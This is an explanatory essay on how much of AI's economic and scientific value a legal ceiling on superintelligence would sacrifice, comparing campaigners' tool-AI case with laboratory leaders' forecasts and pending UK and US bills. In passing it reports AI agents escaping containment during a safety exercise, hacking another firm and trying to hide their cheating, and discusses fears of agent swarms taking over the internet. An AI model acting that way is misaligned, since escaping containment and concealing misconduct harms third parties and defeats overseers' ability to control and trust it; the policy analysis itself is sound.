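# How much of AI's economic and scientific value depends on superintelligence

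## What a superintelligence ceiling would forbid and how its cost is counted

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds the best humans across almost all cognitive work. Nobody has built it yet, but several leading AI companies are trying to. Since 2025, a campaign to stop them has moved from an open letter to bills before the British and American legislatures. These bills would impose a ceiling, a rule that forbids building AI above a stated level but allows AI below it.

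Part of the case for a ceiling is that it would sacrifice few of AI's benefits. Andrea Miotti, who heads ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for a ban, promises in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* to spare AI in general, which he calls "vital for defence, science, and economic competitiveness". Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, likewise expects "beneficial applications to flourish" with no sacrifice of growth. Opponents expect a ban to sacrifice a great deal. As the progressive news site Common Dreams summarises their view, machines far beyond human ability could cure diseases, eliminate scarcity and make discoveries that would otherwise take centuries. The two sides disagree about whether the benefits lie above or below the ceiling, so the dispute cannot be settled, or even stated properly, until somebody defines where the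 ceiling is.

### Four kinds of AI

Tool AI extends what people can do but does not act as an independent worker or researcher. A program that predicts protein structures for a biologist is a tool, and so is a chatbot that drafts a contract for a lawyer to check. A tool can be superhuman at its one task, as chess programs have been for decades.

A human-level agent can do a skilled person's work without supervision and at about the same quality, so an employer could use it in place of a worker. It need not be smarter than the tool, which a person has to supervise.

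Automated AI research means AI systems doing most or all of the work of designing better AI systems. It is a use of AI rather than a level of ability, since a large team of human-level agents might be able to do it. It is a separate category because it could take AI from human level to superintelligence, perhaps quickly.

Superintelligence is the remaining kind, and politicians use the word far more loosely than the definition above. President Trump announced in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because the word artificial "makes it sound fake", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). In that usage, every chatbot is superintelligence, and banning it would mean banning AI. The technology site Gizmodo calls the term "nebulous", which is fair. Campaigners also stretch the term, but differently. In the magazine Persuasion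 in June 2026, Miotti emphasized independence, describing agents that pursue their own objectives without human control.

The strongest systems of late 2026 do not fit neatly into any of the four kinds. In some fields they already outperform people. Miotti's article in Persuasion quotes the head of the US National Security Agency as saying that Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic, broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise that summer and hacked another firm, Hugging Face. But people still direct research. Common Dreams reported in November that an Anthropic mathematician, working with the company's Claude model, believes he has proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim that remains unverified. In the same report, Alexander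 Wang, who leads AI at Meta, says forthcoming models could automate AI research.

### Three places to draw the line

A legislator could draw the line at autonomy. *Engineering the future*, a chapter of Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep The Future Human*, gives the fullest account of this option. Aguirre co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind the 2025 open letter. He would forbid AI that combines autonomy, generality and high capability. AI with one or two of these properties would stay lawful, though he wants great care with any system that has two. Developers could still build superhuman but narrow systems, and general systems that answer questions without acting on their own. People would have to take the key decisions, and the makers of any system that acts by itself would have to give a numerical guarantee that limits what it can do. These rules would forbid unsupervised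 human-level agents. Aguirre rejects "a server farm full of a million digital geniuses" in favour of better instruments for existing scientists.

The ceiling could instead ban AI that is superhuman in most fields. A firm could then legally run any number of human-level agents, even a million.

The law could instead forbid automated AI research. Human-level agents could still keep accounts and run chemistry laboratories, but they could not design their successors. Superintelligence itself would remain legal, and human researchers might still reach it, though more slowly.

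| | Line at autonomy | Line at superhuman ability | Line at automated AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool AI | Lawful | Lawful | Lawful |
| Human-level agent | Forbidden if general | Lawful | Lawful outside AI research |
| Automated AI research | Forbidden unless people direct it | Lawful until it yields superintelligence | Forbidden |
| Superintelligence | Forbidden | Forbidden | Not named, but harder to reach |

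How much of AI's value a ceiling would take away therefore depends on where the line is drawn and where the value comes from. If most of the value comes from better tools, all three lines would sacrifice little of it. If it comes from replacing scarce skilled labour, the autonomy line would sacrifice much of it and the superhuman line would not; the research institute RAND has simulated the size of that gap. If it comes from discoveries that no number of human-level minds could make, every line would sacrifice much of it. And if the gains from human-level agents depend mostly on their improving AI itself, a ban on automated research could sacrifice nearly as much as a ban on the agents. Nobody can defend an autonomy line by pointing to what millions of human-level agents would achieve, because the line would forbid those agents.

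### The texts of the proposals

The October 2025 statement is the shortest. Its signatories, who include AI scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable and the public firmly supports it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's press release, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The statement's own preamble, which the blogger thezvi reprints in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sets a higher bar by requiring that the AI can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The prohibition would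 therefore cover a system that beat every expert at two thirds of cognitive work and lagged at the rest if it used the press release's definition, but not if it used the preamble's.

Human-level agents would stay legal under either wording, but it is less clear that the signatories want them. Hardin describes them as calling for "controllable AI tools that solve specific problems" and quotes Aguirre's objection to AI "designed to replace people". The publicity for the statement thus draws the line at autonomy again, while the statement itself draws it at superhuman ability.

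ControlAI's draft UK *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* instead defines superintelligence by the harm it could do. The term covers an AI system that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its power to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Taken alone, this definition would permit AI that surpassed every human scientist, provided it lacked that power.

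The rest of the draft sets a much lower limit. It would make it an offence to work towards a "material improvement" in an AI system's ability to independently exercise any of four "precursor skills": cyberattack, harmful manipulation of people, the development of dangerous technologies, and the acquisition of money. The last matters most for the economy. It covers an AI system that can, with only nominal human involvement, direct activity that earns enough revenue to buy services or hire staff. An agent that ran a small company by itself would seem to qualify, so the draft would cover some human-level agents even though it doesn't mention them.

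Under the draft law, automating AI research or the design of AI chips is a separate offence. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, the same as for building superintelligence. AI can still assist if a person has specified or approved the goals and methods "in advance of each material stage" of the work. Any AI the draft does not forbid stays legal, subject to precautions that the government must keep proportionate to the risk. A developer charged with intentionally working towards superintelligence could not argue in defence that the work was "intended to produce benefits of any kind", so only Parliament would weigh the benefits, when it passed the law.

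Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced a bill of the same name on 8 September 2026. ControlAI drafted it, and the definition quoted in Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* matches the draft's almost word for word. The bill would also restrict precursors and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Sobel told Parliament that AI promises "vast benefits for science, medicine and the UK's prosperity" and that superintelligence is different because it "would not be a tool". He did not address agents that are neither tools nor superintelligent. The bill has poor prospects because the government will not back it (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*), though ministers are exploring narrower measures.

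In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. Their 3 September summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applied the word to AI able to "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and to AI that somebody could easily modify to do so. This version would have outlawed human-level agents and arguably some systems already on sale. When the two introduced the bill on 23 September, their release, which Orlando Advocate reprints as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defined superintelligence as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. Without the words "match or", the definition no longer covers an AI worker that is only as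 good as a person, unless it could destroy or disempower humanity.

Two further provisions make the new line less clear. One restricts AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Casar adds the capacity to develop new AI in place of humans, so the bill also contains the research line. Deception is an awkward test because, read literally, it would cover existing systems such as the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which tried to hide their cheating, according to Axios.

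The other provision is a temporary pause on "advanced" AI, meaning systems whose training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Companies could not train or fine-tune such systems, or deploy unreleased ones, until a new federal department has staff and rules in place, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* explains that advanced models would then need a licence. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and spoke of "medical breakthroughs". Smaller systems would be exempt, and so, it seems, would the use of models already released. But a threshold in computing operations does not distinguish tools from agents, so a large model built purely to help find drugs would have to wait with the others. Both chambers' versions were still in committee in November 2026.

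### Counting the value forgone

The value forgone equals the benefits expected without a ceiling minus those expected with one, over a stated period. Most of the difficulty is in choosing what to compare.

The cost of a ceiling is the difference in value between a future with it and a future without it. Comparing a world with superintelligence to today's AI exaggerates that cost, because permitted AI would keep improving. Keep The Future Human expects companies to redirect their money into making smaller systems better and more specialised. The cost also depends on when superintelligence would otherwise arrive. If it would have taken forty years, or is impossible, a ceiling set at superhuman ability would cost nothing for a long time, although a ban on precursors would start to cost something at once. Developers might also slow down without a ban. Miotti notes that the heads of Anthropic,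 OpenAI and xAI have themselves called for "pacing" AI development. If they would have slowed down anyway, that part of the delay is not a cost of the ban.

The estimated cost of a ceiling depends on how many years are counted, because growth compounds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an economy of size 100 grows by 2% a year under a ceiling and by 5% without one. After ten years, its size would be 122 with the ceiling and 163 without it, a loss of a quarter of potential output. After thirty years, the figures would be 181 and 432, a loss of more than half. Two people who agree about AI could therefore reach very different estimates by choosing different periods.

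A permanent ceiling can also cost far more than a temporary one. If the law lifts the ceiling in the example after ten years, and growth then rises to 5%, the economy reaches 323 by year thirty. It reaches 432 about six years later than it would have without the ceiling, and that lag never grows. Under a permanent ceiling, the lag grows every year. The October 2025 statement asks for a ban with conditions for lifting it, so the loss is a delay if those conditions can ever be met. The bill from Sanders and Casar would ban superintelligence permanently, although a later Congress could repeal it. Aguirre treats the loss as a delay. In Keep The Future Human, he grants that cures for disease would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but argues that "almost everyone" will still collect the rewards if humanity waits until superintelligence is safe. The people who die in the meantime will not,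 and much of the dispute about delay is over how much weight to give them.

GDP and welfare can give different answers. GDP measures what people pay for. A cheap pill that added five healthy years to every life would be among the greatest gains in history, yet it might barely raise GDP. A proof of a famous conjecture adds almost nothing to output in the year it appears. Conversely, if human-level agents do the work of millions of people for less money, GDP rises, but the people who lose their jobs may be worse off. Aguirre expects far fewer jobs to be handed over entirely to AI agents if the autonomy line holds, and in a GDP estimate that would appear only as a loss.

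Finally, the usual way of counting assumes that the forbidden systems would have been safe. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the American bill, disagrees, saying that superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). If superintelligence would bring a benefit B if it went right and a loss L if it went wrong, and the chance of its going wrong is p, the expected gain from building it is (1 − p)B − pL, which is smaller than B and could be negative. Value forgone includes all of B, so it is the largest possible loss from a ceiling under a given forecast of what AI can do. Someone who thinks p is high can accept a very large estimate of value forgone and still want the ban.

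## The case that tools and human-level AI can deliver most of the benefits

Most people who want to cap AI capabilities say a cap would sacrifice few of the benefits. They expect AI that people can control to deliver the cures, safer roads and cheaper goods that others hope to get from superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre has worked out this view in the most detail, starting from what makes an AI system dangerous.

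### Aguirre's three properties

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) traces the danger of AI to a combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence. An AI system is strongly autonomous if it can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight, or could easily be modified to do so. It is strongly general if it can do many kinds of task, including some that its developers never trained it for. It is strongly intelligent if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. Humans have all three properties, and an AI system that had them could replace people entirely. A system that lacks any of the three still needs people to act on its answers, handle work outside its field or supply expertise.

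| Strong in | Example | What the developer would need |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A bot that bids in auctions | A safety case before release, if the risk warrants it |
| Generality | A small language model | The same |
| Intelligence | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | The same |
| Autonomy and generality | A personal assistant of limited ability | Registration before training, then a safety case and an independent audit |
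| Autonomy and intelligence | A self-driving car | The same |
| Generality and intelligence | An expert system that answers questions but cannot act | The same |

A safety case is a documented argument that the risk of serious harm is acceptably low. For a system with all three properties, Aguirre would also require a government to approve the safety plan before training, and the developer to guarantee a limit on the risk before release. Nobody can currently give that guarantee, so the requirement is in practice a ban. He would prohibit any system that exceeds 10²⁷ computing operations in training, or 10²⁰ per second in use, until an international agreement raises the cap.

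Much of the commercial value probably lies in the systems in the last row of the table, which are also the hardest to police. Aguirre concedes in Keep The Future Human that developers may struggle to build a highly general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. By his definition, a system that is easy to convert already counts as autonomous. He suggests training models to be poor at planning, or assembling a capable system from limited parts that people can monitor. Developers could also use half of a computing budget for general training and half for training in a narrow field, which he expects would produce superhuman skill in that field backed by near-human general intelligence. These are research ideas, and he does not claim that anyone has shown they work at scale.

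AI has also advanced since he wrote. In March 2025 he judged that tools were probably manageable as long as they stayed comparable in power to the best systems then available. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have all three properties. No system exceeded his limit when he proposed it, but some probably do now, so companies would have to withdraw or restrict systems they already have.

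### What AlphaFold shows

Supporters of tool AI most often cite AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does in the body. Working out one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the protein's amino acid sequence, often about as accurately as an experiment. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

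AlphaFold is narrow because it does little besides predict protein structures. It cannot read a paper, choose a disease to study or plan an experiment, and it takes no action of its own. It is also small, with Aguirre putting the computation behind it at a hundred-thousandth of that behind GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. Based on his estimate for GPT-4, that is about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, or one five-millionth of his cap and one 50,000th of the threshold for the temporary pause in the Sanders and Casar bill.

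But knowing a protein's shape is only one part of finding a drug. AlphaFold mostly predicts a single, static shape, whereas real proteins move and some have no fixed shape. Researchers still need experiments and clinical trials to find out which protein to target in a given disease, and whether a molecule that binds to it will be safe in a patient.

Protein folding was also unusually well suited to AI. Its answers can be checked, and biologists had spent decades determining protein shapes by experiment, which gave DeepMind well over 100,000 solved examples to train on. There is no comparable set of cured Alzheimer's cases to learn from. AlphaFold proves that a narrow system can achieve something of great scientific value, but it is weak evidence of how many other problems the same approach could solve.

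### How much the supporters expect to keep

Aguirre's answer is that "we may lose surprisingly little", partly because people have barely begun to use the AI they already have. He also thinks science is short of good instruments rather than of minds. "We don't need AI to be a nuclear physicist", he argues, because nuclear physicists already exist and would gain enormously from better tools. This argument is persuasive where a field has enough experts and tedious or difficult calculation slows them down. It is weaker where experts are scarce, since a diagnostic tool that needs a doctor to check it is of little use in a district without doctors. It is weakest for problems that no expert has yet been able to solve.

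He also cites modelling by the economist Anton Korinek and colleagues, in which wages and productivity rise together while AI takes over parts of people's jobs. Once AI takes over too much, productivity keeps rising but wages collapse. Capping automation below that point would preserve the wage gains, so most people might be better off even though the economy would produce less.

Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, argues in his 2024 essay *The Hopium Wars* that tool AI can accomplish almost everything that people are currently excited about using AI for. His list starts with medicine, where he cites the Nobel Prize as evidence, and continues with fewer road deaths, cleaner energy and personalised education. Web Summit's *The 95% AI* (2025), a machine-written summary of one of his talks, adds drug discovery and new materials. He concludes that artificial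 general intelligence (AGI) "does not add much value at the present time" beyond what tools will deliver, and that it would be worth waiting another couple of decades for. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as humans, so his conclusion applies to human-level agents as well as superintelligence.

Tegmark lists applications without showing that a tool would do as much for each of them as an agent would. His argument also depends partly on how he defines tool AI, which is AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Self-driving cars qualify, although they act on their own, and a human-level agent would qualify once people learned to control it. Under that definition, it is almost trivially true that tools can do nearly everything people want from AI, but the claim is much less useful for judging how much would still be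 possible if autonomous agents were banned.

Miotti says AI for defence, science and competitiveness would stay lawful under a ban, but he gives no figures. His legal claim also needs qualifying, because the precursor skills in his organisation's British bill include cyberattack, which armed forces might want AI to have, and acquiring money, which companies might want it to have.

Aguirre, Tegmark and Miotti do not appear to have estimated what share of the benefits a ceiling would keep. The 95% in Web Summit's title is the share of Americans who, according to Tegmark, prefer problem-solving tools to superintelligence. The closest to an estimate is a remark Aguirre quotes from Michael Webb, an economist formerly at DeepMind, who thinks models no larger than GPT-4 could power "20 or 30 years of incredible economic growth". But Webb is describing how long the growth would last, and an economy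 could grow that fast for thirty years and still end up far poorer than one with superintelligence.

Tegmark also writes that tool AI would enrich both the United States and China by a much greater factor than either could gain by extending its dominance to the whole planet. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if dominance means a share of that output, his claim implies that Americans would become much more than four times richer. He doesn't say when this would happen or show how he calculated it.

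Others repeat the conclusion without adding evidence. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, whom Hardin quotes, calls superintelligent machines "completely unnecessary", and the abstract of a keynote talk, Unleash's *Tool AI* (2025), promises controllable versions of "virtually all" the applications that excite people most. Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale but Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, also expects useful tools to keep improving if companies stop pursuing superintelligence, but he doubts that it is a real prospect. The campaign has some good arguments that tools would keep most of the benefits, but no measurements, so its belief is a judgement. RAND comes closer to testing it by modelling the difference between tools and agents.

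### Thayer's plan to redirect computing power

Companies might also get more good out of AI, without any ceiling on its capabilities, by using their computing power differently. Joel Thayer, an adviser at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argued for this in November 2026 on the conservative site Townhall. He says that leading developers spend less than 40% of their computing power on running AI for users, though he gives no source for the figure. The rest, in his account, goes into a race to build AI that designs its own successors. He wants each developer to pledge at least 75% to serving businesses, researchers and the public. The outside evaluators whom companies agreed to admit under September's White House accord would check compliance.

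Thayer also proposes that the Genesis Mission, a federal programme that applies AI to science, aim to cure cancer before Trump's term ends. Developers have committed $2.4 billion worth of computing to the programme. He argues that the bottleneck in biomedical discovery may now be computation rather than ideas, but he offers no evidence. Trials of a single drug can also take longer than the roughly two years left in the term.

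His plan would slow the development of stronger AI without stopping it. If his figure is right, the share of computing power that goes to research and training would fall from more than 60% to at most 25%. A developer that started at 60% could use as much computing power for research and training as before once its total had grown 2.4 times.

The plan also may not support the view that tools are enough. Thayer calls the systems he wants to redirect "SI", for superintelligence. He credits unreleased models with resolving hundreds of open problems in mathematics, and he treats a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as settled. If these models are as good as he believes, they are close to the disputed threshold for superintelligence, and a cancer cure from them would not show that AI well below that threshold could have found it.

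Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, raised the same difficulty in a debate with Tegmark in late 2025. In the transcript, published by The Cognitive Revolution as *Superintelligence*, Ball imagines a system that has largely solved mathematics, speeds up several sciences and reasons about law better than any person. He expects something like it by about 2030, thinks it need not threaten humanity, and fears that any legal definition of superintelligence would ban it. Tegmark answered that the law needs no definition, because developers would have to persuade independent experts that their product's benefits outweigh its harms, as drug companies do. His approach avoids the problem of drafting a definition, but it makes the benefits even less certain, because they would depend on what developers could show to be safe.

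### Why agents might displace tools

The main objection to relying on tools comes from the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, who expects agents to drive them out. The first argument in Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is economic. If a person has to approve each decision, the person soon becomes the slowest part of the process. If human checking takes up a share *h* of the total time, the whole process can never run more than 1/*h* times as fast as before, however fast the AI becomes. For example, if checking takes half of the time, the process can at most double in speed.

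Human oversight can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. Gwern writes that by about 2007, human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents are more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think. In statistics, for example, a trial that adapts as results come in can often reach its answer with a fraction of the subjects that a fixed-size trial needs. An agent can also act as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough training it should never do worse than one.

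Events have mostly borne out the economic prediction. AI companies build agents because customers want them and it makes business sense, according to *Aren’t AIs just tools?* from If Anyone Builds It. The argument about intelligence, however, counts many choices a system makes inside its own computation as "actions". One of Gwern's examples is attention, a technique that lets a neural network concentrate on the most relevant parts of its input. AlphaFold uses attention, and nobody considers it autonomous. Longer reasoning brings similar gains. Aguirre reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 56% on a test of graduate-level science questions, while its later models o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, scored 78% and 88%. A system can improve in this way while people still take every action in the outside world. A limit on autonomy would therefore sacrifice speed and the ability to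 run experiments, but would keep some of what makes agents intelligent.

Supporters of a ceiling can also reply that a rule binding everyone removes the competitive pressure. A bank that keeps people in charge of its trading loses to a rival that doesn't, unless the law holds both to the same rule. Aguirre would add strict liability for systems with all three properties, so their developers would pay for harm even when they were not careless. Tools would face ordinary liability, which would make agents more expensive to offer by comparison. Gwern grants that regulation "may slow or stop" the adoption of agents but insists that the pressure will always be there. The pressure would be hardest to contain between countries, because no legislature can bind them all. Tegmark answers that the United States and China would each adopt safety standards out of self-interest and then press everyone else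 to follow.

A universal limit on AI autonomy could stop agents from displacing tools, but tools would still lack the advantage that Gwern describes. The larger that advantage is, the more benefits would be lost under the limit, and the more a country or company could gain by cheating.

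## The case that the largest gains need superhuman AI

The heads of the leading AI companies expect far larger gains from the systems that a ceiling on AI capability would forbid than from AI tools. Dario Amodei, who trained as a biologist and now runs Anthropic, has described these gains in the most detail. He has also changed his mind about how fast to pursue them.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei's forecast in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) concerns what he calls powerful AI. By his definition, it is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems and write difficult software from scratch. It works through a computer as a remote employee would, and can order materials, direct experiments and give people instructions with more skill than the most capable humans. It can spend weeks on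 a task by itself. It has no body, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment. Amodei used the same definition, word for word, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026).

Under this definition, the hardware that trained the model can also run millions of copies of it, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

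Such a system exceeds the best humans, but not necessarily by a wide margin, so it falls between a human-level agent and superintelligence. Aguirre's rules and the Sanders and Casar bill would still forbid it, but the preamble to the October 2025 statement sets a higher threshold and might allow it.

*Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024) reprints Amodei's prediction that powerful AI would fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He argues that a few major discoveries, such as the gene-editing method CRISPR, drive most progress in biology, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. To do this, AI would have to plan and run experiments as a "virtual biologist", because a program that only analyses data would leave most of the work to people.

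The tenfold figure is cautious given his own definition. A million copies running at a hundred times human speed could do as much thinking as a hundred million people, many times the world's research workforce. He expects a much smaller gain because slow experiments, among other things, would hold the copies back.

His growth forecast is looser. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei says he had suggested that sustained growth of 10–20% a year might be possible. An economy doubles in about seven years at 10% and in less than four at 20%. In the 2024 essay, however, he presented 20% as a dream scenario for developing countries, which can grow quickly by adopting what richer ones already have. It is much harder to see how the United States would grow that fast.

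### From "untenable" to a slowdown

In January 2026 Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the method for building powerful AI was too simple, and that authoritarian states would carry on even if every democracy held back. He thought democracies could slow down only slightly, by denying China advanced chips and using the few years this gained them to build AI more carefully.

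By June he was worried about a different delay, in drug approval. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he argued that AI which did most cognitive tasks "far better than humans" could bring extremely rapid growth by speeding up science, technology and business operations, and that AI building better AI might add to that growth. He expected the biggest humanitarian benefits in biomedicine. Regulators would receive many more candidate drugs, with larger effects and fewer side effects, including drugs for diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully. But a candidate typically takes seven or eight years to get through the American or European approval process. Without reform, he wrote, AI would "jam or overload" that system. He wants agencies to decide now what evidence would persuade them to accept AI simulations in place of some animal tests and some of the dose-finding in trials.

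In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) asked for the slowdown he had dismissed in January. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved swarm could do. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. In his view, slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He thought developers could now use the extra time well because current models are capable enough to study.

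Amodei still counts delay as a loss. In the same essay he says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Not building AI at all, he writes, would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers. But he expects little loss from the slowdown he proposes. He thinks even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk, and progress would still seem fast. If companies coordinated, they could keep their commercial advantage and the United States could keep its lead.

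His forecast for biology allows a rough estimate of how long postponing powerful AI would delay cures. If powerful AI does ten ordinary years of research in one, postponing it by a year leaves biology nine ordinary years behind where it would have been, and each cure arrives about eleven months late. Under a permanent ban, if the AI still allowed did nothing to speed up biology, the cures he expects in five to ten years would take 50 to 100, a delay of 45 to 90 years. Any speed-up from the AI still allowed would shorten that delay. The same forecast can therefore support a short pause and count heavily against a permanent ban.

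Amodei now holds roughly that position. At the end of November, his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because of the benefits. The September essay had been more open to a pause. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, it listed a full pause as the last of four possible levels of coordination with China. In November Amodei also proposed a legal speed limit to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", in which AI develops its own successors. In June he had said this process might supercharge growth, so he is now willing to give up some of the possible gains for safety.

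A slowdown of a year or two may not be enough. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks a deal with China. If he is right about the time needed, safety requires several times as much delay as Amodei allows for.

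### What the other laboratory leaders expect

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, explicitly ties the largest gains to superintelligence. In his January 2025 blog post *Reflections*, he wrote that superintelligent tools could take scientific discovery well beyond what people can achieve alone, and thereby make the world much richer. That June, in *The Gentle Singularity*, he imagined people solving high-energy physics one year and beginning to colonise space the next. He did not explain how AI would do this or why many human-level systems could not.

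Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, told the American television programme *60 Minutes* in April 2025 that AI might help end all disease, perhaps within about a decade. He usually talks about artificial general intelligence, by which he means AI with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. That is a human-level standard, although he expects AI to surpass it.

Wang, Meta's AI chief, makes the most ambitious prediction. Common Dreams quotes him as saying that AI could soon become "the greatest contributor of progress across nearly every field", far ahead of the best humans. He expects it to speed up research in biology, weapons and economics. He also writes of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than humans in every field, and warns that humanity could lose control of it.

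Altman and Hassabis are worried too. Altman said he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" (The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*), and Hassabis also supported the proposal (Alberto, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). They can expect large gains from superhuman AI and still worry about it without contradiction, because the abilities that would make such a system useful in a laboratory would also make it hard to stop.

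All four men lead businesses that would profit if investors believed them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and boasts of a potential market worth $30 trillion. He also notes that Anthropic is currently winning the AI race, and a slowdown might help it stay ahead. The four men's confidence is therefore weak evidence without the reasoning behind it. Amodei has published more of his reasoning than the other three.

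### Barnett's argument from growth

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, makes a more general economic argument against pausing AI. Many supporters of a pause say they favour technology and growth and make an exception only for AI, because they consider its risks unique. Barnett thinks this position will become less credible as AI accounts for more of that growth.

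He starts with a prediction from simple growth models that AI able to substitute for human labour raises the growth rate tenfold or more. In these models, labour is normally the only input that nobody can manufacture, so a firm that keeps buying machines for the same number of workers gains less from each new machine. Once machines can also do the workers' jobs, the firm can increase all its inputs together. As an invented example, suppose an AI worker costs $50,000 to build and earns $25,000 a year after running costs. An owner who reinvests those earnings has 50% more AI workers after one year, while the human workforce in most rich countries barely grows. Some of the new AI workers can also do research, which makes all the others more productive.

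If an economy would grow by 2% a year without AI and grows by 20% with it, AI is responsible for nine tenths of the growth. AI would by then also be producing most new inventions and most of the improvement in living standards. Barnett concludes that stopping AI would be much like stopping technology as a whole. He compares it to a pause on electricity in 1880, which would nominally have applied to one technology but would have delayed most of the later ones.

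He also denies that AI's risks are so exceptional. He argues that farming destroyed the world of hunter-gatherers, yet human history continued. He thinks AI systems will be beings whose lives also matter, and that most of what is valuable in the future will happen among digital minds. Someone who accepts this will judge the loss from a ban to be much larger than any estimate based on human welfare. But people have little reason to accept his view if they think human extinction would be a catastrophe whatever came afterwards.

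The economic part of the argument is stronger, but it requires only AI that can replace workers, which human-level agents could do without superintelligence. Barnett's argument therefore counts heavily against Aguirre's line, but a ceiling at superhuman ability would preserve most of the growth that the models predict. Such a ceiling would not resemble a ban on electricity in 1880, though halting AI in general may.

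One reader replied to Barnett that growth would rise comfortably above 5% a year even if AI's basic intelligence stopped improving in 2027, because companies would keep adapting existing models to robots. He thought the remaining obstacles were fairly ordinary engineering problems, such as deciding which robots to mass-produce, and he expected robots to replace at least a tenth of manual labour by 2030 even under a pause. Barnett was confident that this would not happen, with or without a pause. He added that most pause proposals would restrict the supply of AI chips, which robot makers also need to train their systems and to generate training data in simulation.

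Neither of them offered a model to support his figures. Even if the reader is right about 5% growth, a ceiling would still mean giving up a lot of output. After ten years, an economy growing at 20% a year would be almost four times the size of one growing at 5%. The reader gives little weight to this difference because he considers economic growth a lower priority once it is that fast.

### Better minds or more minds

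Amodei's definition of powerful AI combines greater intelligence with greater numbers and speed, so it doesn't show which of these his forecast depends on. If numbers and speed would be enough, most of what he hopes for might still be possible under a ceiling that limited only how intelligent AI could be.

Most of what Amodei wrote in 2024 suggests that the gains would come from the number and speed of AI systems. He forecast progress that human biologists would have made anyway, so his forecast includes no discoveries beyond human minds. He also thought that the rate of major discoveries could rise tenfold or more if there were many more talented, creative researchers. He expected powerful AI to build still more powerful AI, but thought this would matter less than people imagine because each further gain in intelligence would bring a smaller benefit.

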